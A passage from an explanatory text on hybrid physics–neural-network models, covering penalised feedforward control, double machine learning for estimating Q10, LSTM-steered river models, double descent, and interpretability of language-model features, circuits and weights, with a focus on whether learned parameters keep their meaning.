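A modeller can instead give the network every input but penalise any part of its output that the physical model could produce. *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* (2022) introduced a penalty of this kind, and Kon, de Vos and colleagues (2023) applied it to a medical X-ray machine in *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System*. Their physical model uses inertia, gravity and damping to calculate the motor input needed to rotate the machine. A network adds the effects of friction and a trailing cable, which are hard to model.

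To calculate the penalty, they first write the physical model's outputs at all the data points as Mθ, where each column of the matrix M gives the contribution of one parameter. The position of the centre of mass enters nonlinearly, so they fix it at an initial estimate for this step. They then use a singular value decomposition to find a set of perpendicular directions that spans the columns of M. Every output that the physical model can produce is a combination of these directions. During training, they project the network's outputs g onto them and penalise the squared length of the projection:

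loss = ‖u − Mθ − g‖² + λ‖Pg‖²

Here u is the measured input to the motor, P is the projection and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kon and colleagues say that λ = 0.1 works well for most problems. The network can still produce any output that the physical model cannot.

The penalty separated the two parts without making the fit worse. The physical model alone had a typical error of 0.321 volts. A hybrid without the penalty reduced the error to 0.046 volts, but the network's own output was typically 1.410 volts, so the network and the physical model were largely cancelling each other. With the penalty, the error was 0.038 volts and the network's output was 0.325 volts.

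This output is almost exactly as large as the error of the physical model alone, which follows from the algebra. A network flexible enough to produce any g can bring the loss to zero, but only if the remainder u − Mθ has no component that the physical model could explain. The same condition defines the ordinary least-squares fit of the physical model without a network, so any positive λ gives the same θ as leaving the network out.

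*Unifying Model-Based and Neural Network Feedforward* (2022) proves that a penalty of this kind makes the physical coefficients unique, and notes that other penalties could also do this. If the network is fully flexible, penalising the whole size of g has the same effect. *OrthoReg* (2026) finds that, under this size penalty, choosing the physical part amounts to a least-squares projection onto the physical model. The unique value may not be the true one, however. For the machine with friction, it would be 0.566, as with Plumlee's orthogonal discrepancy, while the true value is 0.65.

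In the protein example, the penalised fit can get even the sign of the decay rate wrong. Suppose we fit the protein's rate of change evenly over values of x from 0.5 to 2. Production exceeds decay throughout this range, so the physical term −kx can account for most of the growth only if k is negative. The penalised fit gives k = −0.10, but the true decay rate is 0.8.

The penalty is thus useful when the modeller wants the known physics to explain as much of the data as possible. Kon and colleagues wanted a physical model to serve as a baseline, and they did not compare its mass or damping with independent measurements. The penalty can recover a parameter's true value only if the missing process is also unrelated to the physical terms in the data, and friction is often related to them.

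### Double machine learning

Cohrs and colleagues estimate Q10 by a method from econometrics that separates the physical parameter from the training of the network. Taking logarithms of the respiration model gives

log R = g(X) + θ·f + ε

where g is the logarithm of the base rate, X describes the season, θ is log Q10, f is (T − T_ref)/10 and ε is noise. Averaging over observations with the same X, and writing E[·|X] for such an average, gives

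E[log R|X] = g(X) + θ·E[f|X]

Subtracting this equation from the previous one removes the unknown function:

log R − E[log R|X] = θ·(f − E[f|X]) + ε

One machine-learning model therefore predicts log R from the season, and another predicts f from the season. The researchers subtract both predictions from the observed values and regress what remains of log R on what remains of f. The slope is θ, and Q10 is its exponential. In effect, they ask whether respiration is unusually high on nights that are unusually warm for the time of year. They train the two models on one part of the data and fit the slope on another, then swap the parts so that all the data are used for both.

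Once Q10 is fixed, a network can learn the base rate from R/Q10^f. The network can then take temperature as an input, because training it can no longer change Q10.

The method also reduces regularisation bias. Regularisation keeps a learned function simple, for example by dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. This can make the learned seasonal curve too flat, and in joint training Q10 may change to make up the difference. Suppose instead that the two predictions in double machine learning have errors a for log R and b for f. If V is the variance of f around its seasonal average, the slope settles at

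θ + (E[ab] − θ·E[b²])/(V + E[b²])

Each error term is a product of two prediction errors, so if both are small, the bias is much smaller than either. Statisticians call this insensitivity to small errors Neyman orthogonality.

Suppose half of the variance of f is seasonal, log R_b rises one-for-one with the seasonal part, and regularisation makes every learned seasonal curve 10 per cent too flat. If the true Q10 is 1.5, subtracting the estimate of log R_b and regressing the rest on f would give 1.58. Double machine learning would give 1.515.

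Cohrs and colleagues compared the methods on 100 simulated datasets at each of several sizes, and then on night-time measurements from Neustift in Austria:

| Method, without dropout | Simulated data (true Q10 = 1.5) | Neustift |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, network receives temperature | 2.1 to 2.3 | 2.82 |
| Joint training, network does not receive temperature | Approaches 1.5 as data grow | 1.32 |
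| Double machine learning | Approaches 1.5 faster | 1.41 |

With dropout, joint training substantially overestimated Q10 in small samples when the network did not receive temperature as an input, and its estimates approached the true value of 1.5 only slowly as the sample grew. Dropout hardly changed the estimates from double machine learning. When the network did receive temperature, dropout brought the estimates closer to 1.5 because it restricted what the network could learn.

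The simulations support the claim about regularisation, but the Neustift results distinguish less clearly between the methods. Cohrs and colleagues point out that 1.41 agrees with an earlier estimate of 1.41 ± 0.1 across many ecosystems. That range also includes 1.32, the average from joint training without temperature, though individual runs varied between 1 and 2. The agreement is also not fully independent, because both studies controlled for seasonal effects and Reichstein and Carvalhais worked on both.

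Double machine learning removes the ambiguity in Q10 only because g depends on the season and not on temperature, the same restriction that made joint training work. It also requires temperature to vary among observations from the same season.

The estimate is causal only under further assumptions. The modeller must include everything that affects both temperature and respiration, since omitting one of these causes would bias Q10, just as omitting age biased the effect of sodium. Including a common effect of the two would also cause bias, as including urinary protein did. For Neustift, Cohrs and colleagues included the dryness of the air, which temperature affects and which affects respiration. Their Q10 therefore describes only the direct effect of temperature, not the effect it has by drying the air. Even this interpretation requires that no hidden factor affects both dryness and respiration.

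The method works only for models in which the parameter multiplies a known function of one input and the learned part does not depend on that input. It cannot recover the protein's decay rate k, because U depends on x, and predicting x from x leaves no variation from which to estimate k. A biologist would need a different experiment, such as blocking production and watching the protein decay.

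## River models steered by neural networks

In the hybrid models of the previous section, a network replaced a missing term while the physical parameters stayed constant over time. Hydrologists have also built hybrids in which the network sets the physical parameters and can change them every day. Tests on hundreds of real rivers show how far these parameters can lose their physical meaning while the model's predictions stay accurate.

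### Water stores and daily parameters

A conceptual river model treats a basin, the land that drains to a given point on a river, as a few connected stores of water. *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) used one called the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM). Rain and melted snow enter the soil, but on very wet days, any amount above a threshold goes to a fast-flow store instead. Some of the soil water evaporates, and some drains into two slower stores, interflow and baseflow. The river's flow is the sum of the outflows from the fast-flow, interflow and baseflow stores.

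The model has eight parameters. Two of them determine how much of the incoming water the soil passes on:

water leaving the soil = water entering the soil × (s/s_max)^β

Here s is the amount of water in the soil, s_max is the most it can hold, and β controls the shape of the relationship. Three other parameters set how quickly the remaining stores empty. A store containing S releases S/k per day, so with k = 50 days it loses 2 per cent of its water daily. The last three govern snowmelt, the threshold for fast flow, and the split between the two slow stores. In an ordinary calibration, the modeller looks for one set of parameter values for each basin that reproduces the recorded flow.

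In the hybrid, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) chooses the parameters. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a set of internal numbers, so its output can depend on the weather months earlier. This one reads the daily rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation, along with 22 fixed attributes of the basin. Each day it produces eight numbers, one per parameter, and a simple formula confines each parameter θ to a plausible range:

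θ = θ_min + S(o)·(θ_max − θ_min)

where o is the network's output and S rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Without these limits, training failed to produce a working river model. SHM then calculates the day's flow with the day's parameters. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error in the flow, and uses no measurements of anything inside the basin.

### Accuracy with good and bad physics

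Hydrologists usually score such models by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

A perfect model has a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 1. A model that is no better than always predicting the river's average flow scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. An NSE of 0.87 means that the mean squared error is 13 per cent of the variance of the flow.

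Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained their networks on 17 years of data from British rivers and tested them on 669 basins over a later period of 11 years. They also tried two deliberately poor physical models. One was a single bucket. The other had an implausible structure, in which rain first enters the slow baseflow store, then the interflow store and only then the soil. The median scores were as follows:

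| Physical model | Constant parameters | Daily parameters from an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Implausible structure | 0.51 | 0.80 |

An LSTM that predicted the flow without any physical model scored 0.87. The hybrid with the implausible structure did better than the ordinary SHM in 60 per cent of basins, although the researchers had calibrated SHM separately for each basin. Reservoirs and water withdrawals, which SHM does not represent, don't explain its lower accuracy. In 60 nearly natural basins, SHM again scored 0.76, while the LSTM and the three hybrids scored between 0.82 and 0.88.

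Most of the bucket's improvement comes from its arithmetic. It releases S/k, where S is the stored water, and the network can set k anywhere from 1 to 500 days. If the bucket holds 100 millimetres of water (as a depth over the whole basin), the network can produce any flow from 0.2 to 100 millimetres a day. So k is just S divided by whatever flow the network predicts, and no longer describes how quickly the basin drains. This is an extreme case of a learned component absorbing a physical parameter.

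The only physical constraint left is the conservation of water, so the bucket can't release water it never received. Even this constraint is loose, because the network also controls a factor between 0 and 1.5 that multiplies evaporation.

Requiring a model to conserve water can make it less accurate. The SHM hybrid scored below zero in 44 basins, compared with 3 for the LSTM alone. The ordinary SHM also performed worst in 37 of those 44, which suggests errors in the rainfall or evaporation data. An LSTM can learn to correct for a rain gauge that reads too low, but a model that conserves water cannot add the missing water. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* finds that forcing the water balance to close appears to make river models less accurate overall.

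Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against using these hybrids to choose between physical models on accuracy alone. In their own results, accuracy alone would favour the single bucket over SHM.

### Soil moisture as a test of meaning

One reason to prefer a hybrid to a pure LSTM is that the hybrid's stores have names and units, so it might predict quantities that were not in its training data. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested this by comparing the water level in the soil store with soil moisture estimates from ERA5-Land, a reanalysis dataset. The median correlation for the SHM hybrid was 0.86, and they concluded that the hybrid represented the soil well.

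But the test barely distinguishes good physics from bad. The correlation was 0.85 for the hybrid with the implausible structure and 0.82 for the single bucket. The ordinary SHM also reached 0.86, so adding the network did not improve the correlation. The researchers attribute the similar scores to rainfall and evaporation, which strongly affect soil moisture and which all of these models receive as inputs. Almost any store that fills when it rains and empties as water evaporates will track soil moisture fairly closely.

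Correlation also ignores scale. If a model's soil store always held a fifth of the real amount of water, the correlation would still be perfect, so the test provides little evidence about s_max. For one river in a later study by the same group, the implausible model had an s_max of 399 millimetres when its parameters were constant and an average of 84 millimetres when they varied daily. We could not tell from a correlation which value is closer to the soil's capacity.

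A network without any soil store did better still. Lees and colleagues had earlier trained an LSTM on the flow of British rivers and then fitted a probe, a small linear model that predicts soil moisture from the LSTM's internal numbers. The probe's predictions had a median correlation of 0.90 with the same reference data. This comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was fitted to soil-moisture data and the hybrid was not. But a linear probe needs few data points, so the hybrid's ability to work without soil-moisture data matters mainly where such data are very scarce, and there the ordinary SHM performs just as well.

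Wang and Gupta (2026), in *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, trained small water-conserving networks on 513 basins in the United States, with one unit meant to represent snow and another soil. Training on river flow changes both units, so Wang and Gupta likewise advise against reading them as literal stores of snow and soil water.

### What the daily changes reveal

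If SHM described a basin perfectly, constant parameters would be enough. The network can affect the predicted flow only through the parameters, so whatever SHM leaves out has to appear as changes in them.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues plotted these changes for two basins. In the first, s_max and β rise in dry periods and fall in wet ones, so the soil passes on less water when the river is low. The emptying time of the baseflow store also follows the seasons, which fits with water moving more slowly through dry soil. In the second basin, most parameters change sharply from day to day. Daily parameters raised the NSE there from 0.73 to 0.90, a gain four times as large as in the first basin. The researchers argue that the sharp changes compensate for processes that SHM lacks. This seems right, since the amount of water that soil can hold doesn't change overnight, but two basins are not much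 evidence for a general pattern.

Smooth seasonal changes in parameters can also mislead, although they are easier to believe. Suppose the soil holds 100 millimetres of water, with s_max = 200 and β = 2. It then passes on a quarter of any rain. If the real basin passes on half, the network can correct the prediction by lowering s_max to 141 or β to 1. Either change gives the same flow that day, so we can't tell from that flow whether the soil's capacity fell or its response changed.

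### Measuring the network's share of the work

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, propose a way to measure how much the network has to compensate. They start from the spread of the daily parameter values, which they summarize by their entropy:

H = −∫ p(x)·log p(x) dx

where p is the probability density of the values over time. If a parameter is spread evenly over a range of width w, its entropy is log w. That is 0 for a width of 1 and −2.3 for a width of 0.1, and it falls without limit as the parameter becomes constant. Lower entropy therefore means less variation.

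The first test used artificial rivers, whose flows were generated by a known model from real British weather. This model had one store that released S^β/k per day, with β = 1.2, k = 24 and a factor of 0.8 on evaporation. Several hybrids trained on these flows all fitted them almost perfectly. When the hybrid contained the true equations, the network found the three true values and held them nearly constant. When the equations were wrong, the parameters kept changing. For example, when a hybrid lacked the exponent β, its network compensated by raising k at low flows and reducing it at high flows.

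Another hybrid added an unnecessary parameter to the true equations, a minimum level of storage below which no water flows out. The network set this parameter to a constant zero, which switches it off, and again found the true values of the other three. Here the parameters kept their physical meaning in a larger model class. But the artificial data had no noise, so the test was easier than fitting data from any real river.

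This example also exposed a flaw in the measure. The model with the unnecessary parameter had lower entropy than the true model, because an extra parameter that hardly varies adds a large negative amount to the total. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore switched to the entropy of the LSTM's internal values, because they could keep the number of these values the same in every model. The true model had the lowest entropy on this new measure. They use an LSTM without a physical model as the reference. If a hybrid's LSTM has lower entropy than the reference, the physics has made the task easier, and if it has higher entropy, the network is probably compensating for something.

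On real British rivers, the physics mostly made the task harder:

| Model | Median entropy of the LSTM |
|---|---|
| LSTM alone | −151.2 |
| Hybrid with implausible structure | −128.2 |
| Hybrid with SHM | −113.1 |
| Hybrid with single bucket | −111.0 |

The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91 per cent of the 671 basins, and the SHM hybrid in only eight. Making each of the LSTM's 64 internal numbers vary over a range 1.8 times as wide would raise its entropy by 38, which is the gap between the two median entropies.

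Surprisingly, the implausible structure had the lowest median entropy of the three hybrids. To find out why, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined one basin where it had the lowest entropy of all the models. There, s_max closely follows the amount of water in the soil, s, so s/s_max stays close to 1 and nearly all the water that enters the soil store leaves at once. The level of the baseflow store stays almost flat, so that store also has little effect. The network had in effect turned three stores in the wrong order into one store with a delay.

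In the same basin, the SHM hybrid stopped using its baseflow store and sent most of the water through the fast-flow store. It predicted much the same flow as the ordinary SHM, which was already accurate there. Someone who saw only the predictions would have assumed that the structure of SHM was intact. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that many models called physics-informed may be better described as "physics-ignored".

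### The referees' objections

In the published reviews, the referees disputed how much entropy can show. One anonymous referee objected that entropy measures variability, not correctness. A network might bypass a badly wrong component and so lower the entropy without making the model more realistic. Álvarez Chaves's *Author's response* (2025) replies that a bypassed component is itself useful information, and that the measure is a diagnostic tool, not a rule for selecting models. The referee was not satisfied, and a second *Author's response* (2025) quotes the editor's summary that critical logical issues remained, "warranting rejection in the current form". The journal accepted the paper after two rounds of major revision.

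The referee seems to be right about what entropy can show, and the river where the implausible structure had the lowest entropy illustrates the problem. The published paper acknowledges that low entropy does not prove that the network is consistent with the physics, and recommends inspecting the parameters as well. The best evidence that networks switch off parts of a river model therefore comes from plots of stores and parameters in a single real basin, not from the entropy figures for all 671. The plots show that this can happen, but not how often.

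The same referee argued that letting all eight parameters change daily gives the network too much freedom. The published paper includes a test in which only β changes. The predictions were only slightly better than with constant parameters, so restricting the network limited how much it could compensate. However, the LSTM's internal numbers varied more, as measured by entropy, than when all eight parameters could change.

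A network can also choose the parameters for each basin but keep them constant over time. According to a referee's summary of a preprint by Poudel and Steinschneider (2026), these hybrids predict about as well as those with changing parameters. Constant parameters look more promising for interpretation because they cannot change each day to correct the model's errors, but they can still settle at wrong values, as the slope of the machine did.

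Both sets of referees also criticized the reliance on river flow. Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang, who reviewed the paper together, pointed out that many modellers want hybrids in order to learn about evaporation or soil moisture, even if the flow predictions are no better. They added that fitting flow alone makes equifinality more likely. The anonymous referee suggested training on more variables, such as snow and evaporation, to see whether the implausible structure would still do well. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues replied that they had followed standard practice and left this experiment for later. The experiment would be worth doing because a network that has to match several measured quantities has fewer ways to bypass a store.

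### Extreme floods

Keeping the physics might also help in conditions outside the training data. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, tested this on 531 basins in the United States. They trained the models only on years without a flood of the size expected once in five years, and tested them on years with larger floods. Their hybrid used an LSTM to set the parameters of 16 parallel copies of HBV, a widely used river model that closely resembles SHM. Only two of the 13 parameters in each copy could change over time.

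Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. The LSTM was also slightly better at predicting the peaks of floods with return periods of up to 25 years. For rarer floods, the hybrid did better somewhat more often than the LSTM, but the differences were smaller than those between training runs with different random starting points. For the rarest floods, every model's error was close to 60 per cent of the observed peak, so none was satisfactory.

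One clear advantage of the hybrid was that it could predict higher peaks. An LSTM's prediction is a weighted sum of bounded internal numbers, so the trained network has a ceiling, which here was 83.9 millimetres a day. Some floods exceeded it. The hybrid has no such ceiling, because HBV's stores have no upper limit and water that enters them must eventually leave. The researchers note that excluding large floods from training made the LSTM's problem worse than it would be in practice.

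The LSTM did better than the hybrid in some arid basins, probably because HBV routes all water through its stores and has no direct path for heavy rain that runs off the surface. The hybrid could partly compensate by changing β, but β reached the limit of its permitted range during intense storms.

Having no ceiling is a real benefit of the physical structure, but it depends on conserving water, not on the parameters having their intended meaning. A single bucket with no upper limit would have the same benefit, even though its k is only the stored water divided by the network's prediction.

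## What the weights of a neural network can mean

At least some of the parameters in a hybrid model are named quantities in its physical equations. A neural network used on its own has only weights, sometimes more than it has training examples. Such a network can still predict well, which raises the question of whether its weights, or any of its other parts, represent anything. We start with linear regression, where we can calculate the effect of having too many parameters.

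### More coefficients than observations

Suppose y = β₁x₁ + … + β_p·x_p without noise, and a modeller has fewer observations (n) than coefficients (p). Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. A common choice is the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks, arrives at this fit if every coefficient starts at zero.

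If the rows of a matrix X hold the observed inputs, the minimum-norm fit is

β̂ = Pβ

where P projects onto the space that the n rows span. The data reveal nothing about the part of β outside this space, and the fit sets that part to zero. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the rows favour no direction. The diagonal entries of P always add up to n, so each averages n/p, while the other entries average zero. The average estimate of β_j is therefore (n/p)·β_j. With 100 observations and 1,000 coefficients, the fit returns on average a tenth of each true coefficient.

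The fit also predicts badly, because a new input can point in any direction and most directions lie largely outside the space the data span. On average, it leaves a share 1 − n/p of the variance of y unexplained, which here is 90 per cent.

Predictions improve greatly if the inputs resemble one another. In an invented example, each of the 1,000 inputs is x_j = z + 0.1u_j, where the shared quantity z and all the u_j are independent with variance 1. Only x₁ affects y, with a coefficient of 1. The average estimate of this coefficient is still 0.10, but the fit now leaves only about 0.9 per cent of the variance in y unexplained. The data determine the sum of the coefficients well, and any set with the right sum predicts almost equally well. The differences between coefficients are sloppy directions, like those in the cell models.

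Even the value 0.10 depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. If the modeller records x₁ in units a tenth as large, the minimum-norm fit gives it a coefficient that, converted back, averages about 0.92. The rule compares the coefficients' numerical values without regard to units, so changing the units changes how much of the prediction the fit attributes to each input.

### Double descent

We now add noise with a variance of 0.25 to y, keep 100 observations, and vary the number of near-copies in the model, which always includes x₁. We use ordinary least squares when there are fewer inputs than observations, and the minimum-norm fit when there are more. The table gives approximate averages over many datasets, where prediction error is the amount above the noise variance.

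| Inputs in the model | Squared prediction error | Average estimate of β₁ (true value 1) | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 2.8 | 0.91 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The error peaks near 100 inputs and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Near the peak, the model has barely enough freedom to fit the noise in the data, and it needs large coefficients of opposite signs to do so. With 10,000 inputs, it can fit the same noise with a very small coefficient on each input, and on a new observation these small contributions mostly cancel. The largest model therefore predicts better than the one with 10 inputs, though a modeller who knew to use x₁ alone would get an even lower error, about 0.003.

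The second descent does not make the estimate of β₁ more meaningful. Past the peak, the average estimate moves towards zero because the fit shares the effect of x₁ among ever more near-copies. The scatter of the estimates also shrinks. With 10,000 inputs, every dataset gives nearly the same estimate, about 0.01, although the true value is 1. The predictions and the parameter estimate then both have low variance, but only the parameter estimate is badly biased.

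### Different weights, same function

In a neural network, different weights can also produce exactly the same function. In a layer of 10 units, each contributing v·tanh(wx + u) to the output, reversing the signs of w, u and v in one unit changes nothing, because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). Reordering the units changes nothing either. Together, these changes give 2¹⁰ × 10! = 3,715,891,200 equivalent settings. If tanh is replaced by the function r, which turns negative numbers into zero, there are infinitely many equivalent settings. Multiplying w and u by any positive s and dividing v by s leaves the output unchanged, because r(sa) = s·r(a).

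No individual weight is then structurally identifiable, even if the data determine the function perfectly. Loman and Baker therefore tested the learned curves rather than the weights.

These symmetries alone are a fairly mild problem, like not knowing which of two decay rates to call θ₁. A modeller can remove them by convention, for instance by making every w positive and listing the units in order of size. Spare units create a more serious ambiguity. If two tanh units have the same w and u, only the sum of their v's affects the output, just as only the sum of the coefficients matters when two inputs are identical. Giving every weight a unique value by convention also doesn't make the weight stand for anything.

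### Neurons, directions and superposition

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, have therefore mostly looked for meaning in activations, the numbers a network computes for a given input. The simplest place to look is the activation of a single neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many findings of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

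A direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons, may also have a meaning. Language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. No operation there acts on the coordinates one by one, so someone could rotate them and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing the model's output. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to have a meaning, although a direction may. The probe that read soil moisture from the river LSTM used such a direction.

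The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons by supposing that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a pattern of activation that corresponds to a concept and affects what the network does with it. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

If the first feature is active with strength 1, projecting the activations onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero leaves the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If two features are active at once, each is recovered with strength 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only when few features are active at the same time. The first neuron responds to all three features, so it can't be interpreted as standing for any one of them.

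If superposition is the cause, a neuron is hard to interpret because the network has too few neurons for the features it represents. Under a simple trade-off between size and meaning, neurons would instead be harder to interpret in larger networks. But Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for all their features.

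### Sparse features and whether they are unique

If features are directions and few are active at a time, a second model might be able to find them. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations a as

a ≈ d₁z₁ + d₂z₂ + … + d_m·z_m

where each d is a learned direction, m is usually much larger than the number of neurons, and training forces most of the z's to be zero for any given input. Many of the resulting features are easier to describe than neurons, and changing some of them changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. They can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that stays silent on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over.

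The method may not recover the features the network uses, even if such features exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The regression had the same problem separating the near-copies.

If there were one correct set of features, autoencoders that start from different random weights should all find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. Because the order of features is arbitrary, they paired each feature in one autoencoder with the most similar available feature in another. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' input directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical, and their output directions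 did too.

In Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared only 42 per cent of them. Even among nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features appeared in no other. In Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, two autoencoders shared 30 per cent of their features. Frequently active features were more likely to be shared, and longer training increased the overlap. But many unshared features were also easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Any single run therefore misses meaningful features that another would find.

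Paulo and Belrose conclude that such features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses. The overlap also depends partly on the autoencoder. An older type with a different penalty gave more stable features, and earlier studies of a small model had found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Low overlap therefore does not prove that the network lacks definite features.

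Extra constraints can help, as they did for physical parameters. Barez and colleagues report work that retrains the language model together with its autoencoder and forces the feature directions to be perpendicular, which makes the features recoverable. But retraining changes the model, so these features may not be those of the original.

### More than one circuit

Identifying a feature shows what a network represents, but not how the network uses that representation. To learn how it is used, researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that together produce a behaviour. They usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still reproduces the behaviour.

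Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether this test picks out a single explanation. They trained small networks on Boolean functions (rules that combine true and false inputs) so that they could list every candidate. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from proposed algorithms and looked for them in the network, several algorithms matched. These networks were tiny, so equifinality of explanations does not require billions of weights.

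A related problem arises when researchers try to show that a network implements an algorithm. They map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, usually with a linear mapping, then check that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. One experiment used language models with random weights, which could not work out who receives something in sentences like "John gave a drink to". A flexible mapping still matched them perfectly to an algorithm that solves this task.

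O'Hagan's unconstrained correction function failed in the same way, because it allowed a perfect fit with any value for the machine's efficiency. A perfect match between a network and an algorithm is informative only if the mapping between them is too simple to carry out the algorithm itself.

### Networks with few connections

We can better judge whether size is the obstacle by separating the number of weights a network could use from the number it does use. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and forced most weights to be exactly zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

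They then took 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each. Among models with the same overall accuracy on Python code, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network was not doing the same job.

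The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9.

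A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model and dense models of similar ability both failed in this way. Correctly predicting behaviour on untested inputs is better evidence of understanding than reproducing known behaviour. But this circuit is less tidy than the first. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217.

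The second neuron of the first circuit refers to something outside the model, since anyone can check whether a string began with a double quotation mark, but the weights around it are still only tuning parameters.

Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making a network sparser without changing its total size produces smaller circuits but worse predictions.

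Increasing the network's total size while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. The larger network can represent everything the smaller one can, because it has more places to put the same number of connections, so it is strictly a larger model class. But its circuits were smaller, since each neuron had fewer connections and less need to serve several purposes. This is the clearest case in which enlarging a class of neural networks made them easier to understand, although "easier" means smaller circuits on 20 hand-picked tasks.

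### Can anyone interpret a single weight?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, applied a stricter test to one of these sparse models and three others. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed in a body of text, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and if restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent. Rules that applied to more than half of the text didn't count.

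Many rules worked only on the text that had suggested them:

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6 and 1.5 per cent is hard to attribute to network size. It probably reflects how each model distributes computation across its weights. A dense model spreads each computation over so many weights that deleting one rarely matters much, whereas some weights in a sparse model have large effects, and about a quarter of those passed. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed. The rules also specify only when a weight matters, not what it does.

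### Splitting the weights into components

Retraining is too expensive for most large models, so other researchers try to divide the weights of an existing model into meaningful parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the reasoning behind this: if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

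W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component's vector v determines what information it reads, and its vector u is the direction in which it writes the result. Any matrix has infinitely many such decompositions, so the method needs further conditions to choose one.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) require that the model needs as few components as possible for any text, and that the unneeded ones can be fully or partly removed in any combination without changing the output. The second condition rules out giving each training example its own component, because leaving the other components partly on would then change the output.

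Decomposing a language model with 67 million parameters yielded about 10,000 components in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in the text. Many had a recognisable role. For example, one responded to the word "it" and another to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but". A pair of components that directs attention to recent words was spread across several attention heads, so someone studying one head at a time would have seen only pieces of it.

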